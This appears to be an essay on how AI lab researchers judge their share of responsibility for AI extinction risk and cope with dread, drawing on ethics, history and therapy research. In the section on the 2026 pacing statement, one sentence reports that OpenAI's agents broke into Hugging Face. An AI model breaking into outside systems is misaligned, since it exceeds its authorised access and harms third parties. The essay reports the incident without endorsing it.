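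A fall in worry that came only after six months in the job would be harder to interpret. New employees see unreleased models and internal safety work, which might have reassured them, but they might also have picked up their colleagues' opinions. To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare capabilities staff, who make the models more powerful, with safety staff who work with the same models. If both groups became less worried by a similar amount, they might have learned something reassuring. A fall only among capabilities staff would be more suspicious.

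Comparing lab employees with outsiders at one point in time would not show whether working at a lab changes people's estimates of the risk, because people who think the risk is low are probably more willing to join. Former employees are a poor comparison too. Some left because their estimates had risen, and those who gave up a large salary have their own reason to believe the lab is dangerous. Nobody seems to have collected estimates from the same people before and after they joined.

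An individual can do a rough version of this test on herself by writing down, before she accepts a job, why she is taking it and what would make her leave. Neel Nanda has stated a condition of this kind, saying he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not think his work lowered the risk. His condition would be easier to check if he had also said what evidence would change his mind.

People's reasons can shift unnoticed if they don't write them down. A researcher might join a lab because it is far ahead of its rivals and can take the time to be careful. When the rivals catch up, she might decide she has to stay because the race is now close. Either reason might be sound, but if she would have stayed whatever the rivals did, she isn't staying because of her view of the race.

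### Weapons scientists at Livermore

Nuclear weapons scientists have also built things that could kill millions of people, and the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how some of them lived with it. In the late 1980s he did fieldwork among the staff of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons, so he was not looking to excuse the staff's work. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes people who had mostly come to see their work as ethical and who did not report being tormented by it.

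The scientists were not all conservatives, and many went to church. They shared the belief that the laboratory built nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them, because each side's weapons would deter the other from attacking. Newcomers gradually learned to think this way through the laboratory's secrecy, jokes and habits. Successful nuclear tests also gave the scientists a sense that they had mastered the weapon, which made it easier to believe that people could keep it under control.

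Gusterson argued that the scientists had learned from their community what to feel about the bomb, just as the activists had learned from theirs. He rejected the activists' usual explanation, that the scientists' calm was denial. His account is a serious rival to dissonance theory, because a new employee who sees sensible, friendly colleagues doing the work without distress may conclude that it is all right before she has felt any conflict to resolve. If so, people who do much the same job at AI labs with different cultures should differ in how much they worry.

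The Livermore scientists also show that people can build something terrible without being miserable. But Gusterson mostly met those who had chosen to work there and stayed. Physicists who could not bear the idea had presumably gone elsewhere, as have AI researchers who turned down or left jobs at the labs.

The comparison is weakest on what each group believes about its work. Livermore's scientists thought their work made a catastrophe less likely, while some capabilities researchers openly say they think theirs makes one more likely. A nuclear weapon also does nothing until somebody decides to use it, whereas people fear that AGI might act against its makers' wishes. Deterrence let the weapons scientists hope that their weapons would never be used, but AI companies intend their products to be used.

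## How much responsibility one researcher bears

Researchers who say that AI is coming anyway and those who say that their work makes it safer are both defending themselves, though perhaps against different charges. One charge is that a researcher contributes to the danger, for example by making a model more capable. The other is that she fails to prevent it, which can trouble even someone who has never trained a model.

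Capabilities researchers mostly face the first charge, while fellows and government testers mostly face the second. A safety researcher at a lab can face both, because a method that keeps a model under control may also help the company sell it.

An engineer who feels guilty for adding to the risk of extinction can stop adding to it by resigning. If she feels guilty for not doing more to prevent extinction, no action will be enough, because there is always something else she could have tried. A researcher who counts the lives lost to an evening off has this second kind of guilt.

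### "Somebody else would have"

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reports that Hinton regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". In that interview, Hinton was talking mainly about people who would misuse AI, fake images and text, and lost jobs, though people now quote the remark as a scientist's answer to having endangered humanity. He also called it an excuse, so he may not have found it convincing.

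Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done his work is fairly plausible historically. Several people had worked out versions of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, before he and two colleagues made it famous in 1986. But another researcher might have needed several more years to get as far as he did, and people who think safety research is short of time would have valued those years highly.

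Hinton can't undo his work, so the argument that someone else would have done it can only console him. An engineer at a frontier lab can use the same argument to decide whether to keep working there, so it matters how much of her work someone else would do if she left.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a thousand researchers together add one percentage point to the risk of human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is:

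8,200,000,000 × 0.01 = 82,000,000

82,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 82,000 per researcher

Suppose also that if any one of them resigned, the lab would hire someone who did 95% of the same work. Her own difference is then the remaining 5%:

82,000 × 0.05 = 4,100

That number is much smaller but still dreadful. Few people would take a job that caused 4,100 extra deaths on the grounds that the next applicant would have caused nearly 78,000 anyway. On these figures, a replacement would have to do about 99.999% of the same work before the researcher made a difference of less than one expected death. So being easy to replace is a weak defence when the stakes are this large, unless she also does some good that outweighs the harm.

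The differences individual researchers make also don't add up to the total harm. If each of a thousand researchers adds 4,100 expected deaths, the sum is 4.1 million, which leaves the other 77.9 million attributed to no one. Each researcher can correctly say that most of her share would have happened without her. Yet if all of them refused and nobody took their places, they would prevent the full 82 million.

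The condition that nobody takes their places is important. A lab that loses one engineer can choose from a long list of applicants, but a lab that loses a thousand will run out of good ones. If there were only 200 suitable replacements in the world, a joint refusal would prevent:

(200 × 4,100) + (800 × 82,000) = 66,420,000

That is about 66,000 for each person who left, or 16 times what she would prevent by leaving alone. If the supply of replacements were endless, the thousand would prevent only 4.1 million between them. To prevent more, the people waiting for their jobs would have to turn them down too.

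Being replaceable also reduces the credit a researcher can claim for good work. If a safety researcher's replacement would find 95% of the faults she finds, she can claim credit for only the other 5%. Many people in the labs rely on the belief that anyone could do the dangerous work but few could do their safety work. This may well be true, since experienced safety researchers are scarce. But people would also like to believe it, so they have reason to consider who would have been hired in their place.

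### Many hands

In his 1980 article on governments, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The person in charge may have known little about it, and blaming the whole organisation means nobody has to answer for anything in particular.

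Thompson preferred to hold individuals responsible for their contributions, taking into account what they knew and could have done. He did not accept that an official is innocent just because a colleague would have done the same thing.

AI labs divide their work at least as finely as governments do. One engineer filters the training data, another makes the chips run faster, and someone else negotiates for electricity, so each can truthfully say that they did not build the dangerous system.

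The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to credit each member of a group with an equal share of the lives the group saves. In his example, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people to rescue them. If you are one of the four, your equal share is 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. If you go by shares, you will join the rescue because 25 is more than ten, and the ten will die even though the miners would have been saved without you. By the same logic, 82,000 is the wrong figure for a researcher to use when she compares two jobs.

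Parfit also thought it was a mistake to look only at what a single act changes. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference, but together they murdered him. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted as causing the harm only the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

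This rule works well for the two gunmen but less well for an AI lab. If many people are willing to replace a researcher who leaves, the group that could have prevented the harm has to include them, even though they have not yet done anything.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be responsible for what they take part in, regardless of how much difference they make individually. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of aircraft took part, and the city would have burned just as badly if any one crew had stayed home. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the raid because he intentionally joined it. He does not think everyone involved is equally guilty, and a commander who chose the target is more to blame than a mechanic.

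On Kutz's view, a researcher is responsible even if someone else would have done her job. But his principle establishes only that she shares responsibility for what her lab does, not whether the lab is doing wrong. The airmen knew they were bombing a city, whereas a lab that takes a 10% risk of killing everyone in the hope of curing most diseases may be doing something monstrous or, if a more reckless rival would otherwise build the technology first, something defensible. Colleagues who fully agree about complicity usually still disagree about whether the lab is doing wrong.

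### Why Rotblat's colleagues stayed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 he heard the project's head, General Groves, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies and dying in their thousands. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay about leaving, that he no longer had any reason to be there. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that point.

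Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right, and they thought the debate over the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait until the end of the war with Japan because they believed the bomb would save American lives. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat adds that reports of Japan's cruelty to prisoners changed many people's minds about using the bomb.

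A few scientists on the Manhattan Project agreed that it should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat counts them among the scientists with a social conscience. He says most scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

Curiosity deserves more attention in discussions of AI, which tend to focus on duty and money. It also makes it easy for researchers to put off reconsidering their work. The scientists who were waiting for the first atomic bomb test saw it in July 1945, and within four weeks the United States had dropped bombs on two cities. A lab researcher who plans to reconsider her position after seeing what the next model can do may keep postponing the decision, because there will be another model after that.

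Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the project. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but he still had to promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore could not inspire anyone else to leave, and in a case like his, influence on colleagues could easily have mattered more than his physics.

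Joseph Rotblat did not think that leaving the Manhattan Project had ended his responsibility for the bomb. He moved into medical physics, where he could be sure his research would help people, and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He helped to organise an exhibition that travelled by train and the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists together to discuss disarmament. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organisation.

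Rotblat described his colleagues from memory 40 years later, having made the opposite choice himself. His account is not self-righteous, since he admits that he might do the same again in a similar war. But his case differs from AI because he left when the rival that justified his work dropped out. A researcher who joined a careful lab to keep careless ones from winning can see that the careless ones are still racing.

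Rotblat's story is more useful as another reason for a researcher to write down in advance what would make her leave. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "red lines", which would make her leave, from "red flags", which would only make her think hard about leaving. One of its warning signs is an organisation starting to close off important sources of criticism.

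### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years studying the dangers of AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to work on the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this possibility.

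Given how little anyone knows about controlling superintelligence, he thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else otherwise will. He doesn't claim that cures and economic growth justify the risk. He would prefer governments and companies to stop anyone from building it until people understand it far better. He thinks every lab's current plan amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to work out how to control it.

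He gives several reasons for taking the job. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading lab can study the newest models, publish frightening results and support regulation with some authority, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also argues that a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. Employees of such an organisation should normally expect to add to the harm, but a particular employee's work may counteract it. Finally, he thinks he is unusually well suited to this job and will learn things there that he could not learn from outside.

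Carlsmith himself raises one of the best objections, which is that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. He replies that a model could also do terrible things while following badly written instructions, and that what the instructions say matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

One reader of the post called it a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, written by someone who then concluded the opposite. The reader thought Carlsmith was rationalising and could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Other readers disagreed with this comment by 16 votes to 3, and one answered that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. The votes are weak evidence against the comment, and the reader had noticed a real omission. Carlsmith says that much of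 his uncertainty is about what else he might be doing, but he declines to discuss it. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether joining was the better choice.

Money is another difficulty. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic. Someone whose job is to judge how Claude should behave might conclude that further training is unsafe, and ideally would not lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith intends to live so that he can afford to leave or to see the shares fall, but he concedes that some risk of bias remains.

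The objection that seems hardest to answer is that every lab can make the same argument. Anthropic can point to OpenAI, OpenAI can point to Google, and all of them can point to China. Carlsmith replies that some companies would continue whatever the others did, so Anthropic would not stop the race by setting an example. That is a reasonable argument against shutting down tomorrow, but it is less reassuring because he says he wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would recognise when it should drop out.

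He is unusually open about all this, which makes his reasoning easier to criticize than that of colleagues who took similar jobs without explaining themselves. By Kutz's standard, his responsibility depends largely on what he is taking part in. He intends to help make Claude safe, but a Claude with a better character is also a better product, and the revenue helps pay for its successor.

### Guilt, moral injury and inflated responsibility

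A researcher may feel more or less responsible than she is. She has good reason to feel guilty if she did something wrong, knew or should have known that it was wrong, and could have acted differently. An engineer who learns that her team skipped a safety test and keeps quiet meets all three conditions, and the way to relieve her guilt is to report the skipped test.

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea in the 1990s from his work with Vietnam veterans, emphasising betrayal by people in authority. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues broadened the idea to include what soldiers themselves had done or failed to prevent. Moral injury often involves shame and a loss of trust, and it can outlast fear for one's own safety.

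The people who tested Astra saw OpenAI release it although they could not vouch for its safety. They might blame themselves for not objecting more strongly or feel that the company ignored them, though there is no evidence that any of them is suffering in this way.

Moral injury does not establish guilt, since a medic can be tormented by a death he could not have prevented. A person who has done great harm can also feel no distress. The idea fits AI awkwardly because the soldiers were distressed about things that had already happened, whereas no AI takeover has killed anyone. A researcher could be morally injured if she has already broken her own rules, for example by helping to release a model she thought was unsafe. Distress about extinction itself is closer to dread.

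The idea of inflated responsibility comes from research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. The psychologist Paul Salkovskis argued in 1985 that people with the disorder often interpret an intrusive thought as a sign that they could be to blame for some harm. He and his colleagues later described the underlying belief that one has pivotal power to cause or prevent a terrible outcome. Someone who notices broken glass on a pavement may feel that she will be to blame if a child is hurt, and go back several times to check that she has removed it all. Each check brings brief relief but makes the next one harder to resist. In a 1995 experiment by Lopatka and Rachman, people who checked compulsively felt less urge to check once the experimenter had taken responsibility for whatever might go wrong.

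Therapists sometimes ask patients who feel overly responsible for a feared event to draw a pie chart. The patient lists everyone and everything else that could contribute to the event, gives each a slice, and draws her own slice last. Usually little of the pie is left for her. The exercise can help a researcher who lies awake because she hasn't yet thought of a way to control superintelligence and feels as if nobody else is trying.

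The pie chart would be a poor way for a capabilities researcher to decide whether to keep her job, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount. Her slice shrinks whenever the lab hires someone, even though her work hasn't changed. Parfit warned against a similar mistake about equal shares. The chart also gives the wrong result for the two gunmen, since it assigns each of them only half the responsibility for the murder.

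The comparison with obsessive-compulsive disorder is also limited because the patient's fears are usually far-fetched, while some AI researchers do have pivotal power. A chief scientist who approves a training run is not deluded if he thinks a lot depends on him. For most others, a practical test is whether the guilt points to something they could do and finish. The engineer who kept quiet about the safety test knows what she has to do. If a researcher would feel guilty whatever they did, even if they worked without a break all their life, the guilt is probably inflated, because nobody can have a duty to do what no single person can do.

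### Promising to slow down together

A group can sometimes do what none of its members could do alone, and in 2026 some lab employees tried to form one. More than 1,100 of them had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* by the time it appeared on 28 July. It warns that AI development could accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the results, and that competition prevents each company and country from slowing down on its own. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

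Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain the problem. Everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind while the others continue. That lab is in much the same position as an engineer who resigns and is replaced by the next applicant.

The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement doesn't ask for a pause and that its signatories disagree with one another. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces their comments from the site, which show this disagreement. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.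 Another, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi considers the statement's vagueness a strength, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it. Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the statement existed but thought it far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might make possible. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

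Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), by the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, companies coordinate their pace, and countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. This is a real concession, because evaluators inside a company can see things it would prefer to keep quiet, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

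People also often point to others. The employees appealed to Washington. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the labs to coordinate among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said that America could not pause because China would not. All of them may be right that they can't solve the problem alone, so Thompson's problem of many hands applies to governments and companies too.

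Critics make the simpler complaint that the signatories went back to work. OpenAI released Astra less than six weeks after its chief scientist signed the statement. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against their public positions, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. The general objection is older than the statement. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* imagines a neighbour who says his chemistry experiment might help cure cancer or might blow up the whole building. You would call the police whether or not you believed him, even if he favoured stricter rules for chemists.

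But the labs, unlike the neighbour, have rivals. A person can consistently want everyone to stop while continuing to work until they do, just as someone can vote for a tax and not pay it before it becomes law. Keeping their jobs does not by itself make the signatories hypocrites. Carlsmith signed and stayed at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon also signed, but resigned six weeks later because he didn't want to contribute to the race.

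But signing mainly addresses the charge that a researcher failed to prevent a catastrophe, and does little about the charge that she contributed to one. If a capabilities researcher's work adds 4,100 expected deaths, it still adds them after she signs, so she needs some other justification for doing it. The claim that no lab can slow down alone is also a little too strong. Altman said that OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a lab can evidently stop for a while if its leaders are frightened enough.

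The statement commits its signatories to nothing. They could have promised, for example, to refuse to work on a particular kind of training run once a certain number of people at rival labs had made the same promise, so that nobody would have to stop alone. One reader of thezvi's post thought open letters from employees work when they pressure the employees' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but doubted that this statement would change American policy.

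Such a promise would need far more people than have signed so far. By one rough count, which used LinkedIn to estimate company sizes, the signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. If they all refused to work on a new model, their employers could look for replacements among the other 96%.

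## Ways of coping and the evidence for them

A researcher who has decided how much responsibility she bears still has to live with the belief that AI might kill everyone. People in the field have borrowed some ways of coping from therapists and made up others. Psychologists have tested several of the borrowed methods on patients, students and hospital staff, but hardly anyone has tested them on people who work on AI.

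### Why weighing the evidence may not help

A standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is to weigh the evidence for a fear. This works by changing the patient's estimate of the danger. If she lowers her estimate of the chance of being sacked from 80% to 5%, her fear falls too.

A safety researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may have spent years on the arguments. Going through them again with a therapist for an hour probably won't change her estimate, so it gives her no reason to feel better. The exercise can even become a habit of checking for reassurance, in which she finds a hopeful argument, feels relieved for an evening, and then needs another.

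Reassessing the likelihood of catastrophe may help newcomers more than people who know the subject well. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some of the scenarios that frighten newcomers end in catastrophe only if many things go wrong, against people's usual incentives. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects advice from across the field, including an essay that compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or of cancer (about 14%). Parents know about those risks and have children anyway. The comparison may comfort someone who believes the 2% estimate, but it offers little to someone who, like Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance at 50%.

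Even a person whose fear that AI could kill everyone holds up under scrutiny usually has other beliefs that might not, such as "if I take Sunday off, it will be my fault." A therapist can usefully work on those beliefs without disputing the main fear.

### Acceptance joined to action

Spencer Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that for many people the best strategy is acceptance, by which he means no longer insisting to themselves that the danger can't be real. He does not mean being content with it or ceasing to fight it. His example is a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve her chances a little. Accepting the diagnosis can help her turn up for her appointments, whereas if she denies it, she may neglect her treatment and the thought of dying will keep coming back.

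Greenberg's explanation is that people judge events against what they expected. Someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam is upset whenever she sees her $7,000 balance, while someone who had $4,000 and received $3,000 is delighted with the same amount. Acceptance means adjusting expectations to fit the facts. A researcher who had always assumed she would live to 85 could then grieve for that assumption once, instead of grieving again each time a new AI model comes out. This is harder than accepting a known bank balance, because she has to get used to a probability of dying from AI and may still live to 85.

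Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a newer relative of standard CBT, largely sets aside whether a thought is true, so in theory it suits a fear that may be justified. People practise noticing a frightening thought as a thought, allowing the fear to be there, working out what they value, and then acting on it. *A workplace Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) intervention* calls the resulting skill psychological flexibility, which roughly means being able to persist or change course according to one's goals and values despite unpleasant feelings.

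ACT has done reasonably well in trials. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of acceptance- and mindfulness-based interventions* pooled seven trials with 488 patients who had anxiety disorders, and found much less anxiety after ACT than after usual care. Without one weak trial with an unusually large effect, the difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which would leave the average ACT patient less anxious than about three quarters of those in usual care. Four trials compared ACT with CBT and found no significant difference, though the estimate slightly favoured CBT. For depression, *Efficacy and acceptability of third-wave psychotherapies in the treatment of depression* found that ACT worked better than the control treatments but did not differ from CBT.

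People with serious illnesses are a closer match for AI researchers than patients with anxiety disorders, many of whom fear things that are unlikely to happen. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on 16 pooled trials with 711 participants. The results are weaker for people nearer death. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) for people with advanced progressive illness*, which also covers their carers and the staff who look after them, reports improvements in most studies and no harm in any. However, only two trials found a statistically significant gain in psychological flexibility, which ACT is supposed to train.

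Results for acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) at work are mixed. *Effectiveness of Organizational Interventions to Reduce Burnout in the Workplace* reports that, among 146 staff in English primary care, an ACT course had a significant effect on burnout by the time it ended but not at the later follow-up, although one component of burnout, mental weariness, stayed lower. *The effectiveness of online acceptance and commitment therapy-based interventions* found that people who took an online course improved more than the comparison group in four of the seven studies that measured burnout.

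ACT therefore seems to relieve distress about as well as CBT does. It may suit AI workers better because it doesn't require them to doubt their fear, but no trial has yet tested this.

The comparison with illness also fails for capabilities researchers, because they contribute to the threat they face and can stop by resigning. Someone who accepts that AI might kill everyone can also come to accept her own part in building it. ACT's work on values addresses this, since a person who decides that her children's future matters most may conclude that she should leave, but an employer who pays for the course has no reason to encourage that conclusion.

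### Motives other than guilt

Greenberg borrows the terms "clean fuel" and "dirty fuel" from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People who run on dirty fuel use harsh self-criticism to make themselves work. Greenberg thinks that this often works, so they are afraid to give it up, but that it does serious psychological harm and may lead to burnout. Clean fuel is any motive that doesn't do such harm, such as curiosity, the company of a collaborator or a promised reward.

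Greenberg doesn't think people can switch motives all at once, and suggests trying a new one on small tasks where little is at stake. Rodriguez gave the example of learning a subject because she feared people would judge her for not knowing it. Greenberg told her to look for another reason to learn it, such as finding it interesting, and to arrange the work around that. She might choose a project that excited her instead of the fastest way through the material. He admits that some people will find no other motive.

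Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *Replacing Guilt*, a long series of essays on the same problem. In the passages that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he argues that once a person has learned what she can from a mistake, tormenting herself adds nothing, and she should take whichever available action is most likely to lead to a good future. He also argues that people despair only over things they value, so despair can remind them what they are working for.

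Soares thinks that only the outcome will count in the end. Duncan Sabien, another writer in the collection, gives nearly the opposite advice, telling people to define victory as having done the best they could with what they had. Soares's view offers little comfort to a researcher who expects to fail, because the outcome is what she fears. Sabien's gives her a goal she can achieve whatever happens, but she could also achieve it by working hard on a useless project. Someone who already believes she never does enough will feel that she has not done her best either.

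Guilt can also come from feeling special. Rodriguez told Greenberg, with some embarrassment, that some of her guilt came from feeling that she was one of the few people who could make a difference. Seeing herself as one contributor among many would be a relief, but she works for an organisation that urges people to be ambitious. Greenberg likes to feel special too, and warned only that it can get in the way of doing good, as when three people knock each other over to be the one who saves a drowning child. He would not try to change her ambition, but would ask what the guilt was achieving.

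Rodriguez had made some progress with a different method, Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which people treat conflicting wishes as separate parts of themselves and listen to each. She wanted a child, but another part of her thought a good person would work 80 hours a week. She listened to that part, decided not to follow it and grieved for the life it wanted. She believes it would otherwise have kept calling her a bad person. Greenberg finds the technique useful as long as people don't take the parts literally.

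Nobody seems to have measured whether AI workers who change their motives feel better or get as much done. The change could also make harmful work easier to continue. Curiosity is about as benign as any motive, yet it was the reason Joseph Rotblat's colleagues most often gave for staying on the atomic bomb project after Germany had abandoned its own.

### Planning for the futures that work can change

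On days when the problem looks hopeless, Rodriguez also divides the possible futures into those in which AI was never going to be a catastrophe, those in which nothing could have prevented one, and those in which people's efforts decide the outcome. She lets herself feel sad about the second group and acts as if she were in the third.

This is a sound way to choose between projects, because a researcher can pick the better one without first settling how likely humanity is to survive. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that humanity's fate can still be changed. If so, one project would raise the chance of survival by one in 1,000 and another by one in 2,000. The first project is twice as good, and would still be twice as good if the 20% were really 2%.

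She can't use the same shortcut to decide how much of her life to give to the project. The better project cuts the overall risk by 0.02 percentage points if the future has a 20% chance of being open, but by only 0.002 points if the chance is 2%. Her decisions about whether to put off having children for the work and whether to save for old age may also depend on which figure is right, since saving makes sense only if she lives that long.

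Greenberg adds that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that work can be worth doing without a high probability of success. He is surely right about certainty, but some people will find a 1% chance of success weak motivation.

People can also take the method too far by making one convenient assumption after another. A researcher might assume that governments will cooperate, that her technique will work on much stronger models and that AGI will not arrive before 2040. If each has a one in five chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is less than 1%. She may think she is being practical while planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against this habit in an essay that offers a much bleaker way to keep going.

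### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The essay's title was a joke, and its last answer half pretended that the whole thing was an April Fool, but he seriously thought that humanity was very likely to lose control of AI and that nobody had a workable plan. He advised, "Don't invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get", a line that Scammell and DivineMango quote.

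The short post *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains Yudkowsky's reasoning. People who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, when they could be doing whatever has the best chance. Some lie in bed depressed, and others spend their tech salaries on short-term pleasures. Ideally they would learn to act on small probabilities, but few people manage it, so Yudkowsky gave them a goal they could reach.

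He measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival, and counted each doubling as one point:

dignity gained = log₂ (new odds ÷ old odds)

A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% moves the odds from 1:999 to 2:998 and earns one point. Raising the chance from 50% to 50.1% earns only about 0.006 of a point, even though, with 8.2 billion people alive, either project saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. People therefore earn the most points on this scale when the outlook is worst, which is presumably why it is encouraging.

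This points system can mislead someone choosing between a safe plan and a risky one. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival. A safe plan would raise it to 2%, while a gamble has an even chance of raising it to 3.5% or changing nothing. The gamble gives a better overall chance, 2.25%, but earns fewer points on average, 0.92 compared with 1.01 for the safe plan. To avoid this mistake, she has to calculate each plan's overall chance before converting it into points.

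The essay may also discourage people from lying or breaking the law in a last attempt to save the world. Those who no longer expect to succeed have less reason to try this, and Yudkowsky did not consider it dignified.

Many readers disliked the essay, and one wrote that it had reduced them to tears. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish calls the framing demotivating and depressing. He prefers an idea from card games, in which a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. He concedes that the strategy is the same and only the connotations differ. To him, dying with dignity suggests a terminally ill patient who is peaceful but has stopped fighting. Greenberg's model of someone who accepts death and fights on is also a terminally ill patient, so the same image can evidently discourage one person and steady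 another. One defender of the essay suggested trying its outlook for an hour or two and dropping it if it did harm.

A writer known as TurnTrout argued that people do not live in a story, so they don't have to be glum just because the universe will probably turn out badly. In his view, they can assess the situation and then do whatever makes them strongest and happiest. This is good advice for those who can follow it, but few people can choose their mood so freely.

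The essay helps only if its forecast is roughly right. A researcher who accepts that forecast because an admired thinker is pessimistic may give up on survival too early. MIRI itself kept working and later decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research, so its staff evidently still thought some outcomes were worth pursuing.

Others prefer to carry on as normally as possible. At a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2022, Clara Collier read from C. S. Lewis's essay on living in an atomic age, in which Lewis says that if the bomb is coming, people should be working, listening to music and bathing their children when it arrives. Lewis was writing for readers who had no say over the bomb, so his advice does not settle whether someone who trains the system she fears should keep doing so.

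### Whether action relieves dread

Some people in Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and that doing even something small was easier to bear than waiting. A couple of respondents complained that they could use the questionnaire to report how hard the work had been on their mental health, but not to report that it had helped.

The survey is weak evidence for the claim. It largely missed people who had tried the work, felt worse and left, and nearly half of its respondents had thought about cutting back or leaving.

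Better evidence comes from the treatment of depression. In behavioural activation, patients list things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy one of them, do it and then rate how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted, and this can break a cycle in which low mood keeps them at home and staying at home lowers their mood. The review that found ACT better than control treatments for depression found the same for behavioural activation. These trials suggest that a despairing researcher should do more of something, but they do not show that it has to be work on AI safety, since the activity can be swimming or seeing a friend.

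Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed nearly 300 students in the United States about their climate anxiety, mental health and climate action. Climate anxiety was less closely tied to symptoms of depression among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with others. The study found no such difference for individual action, such as saving energy at home. The researchers questioned the students only once, so they could not tell whether campaigning protected people or depressed people were less able to campaign. Any benefit might also have come from being with other people rather than from the campaigning itself.

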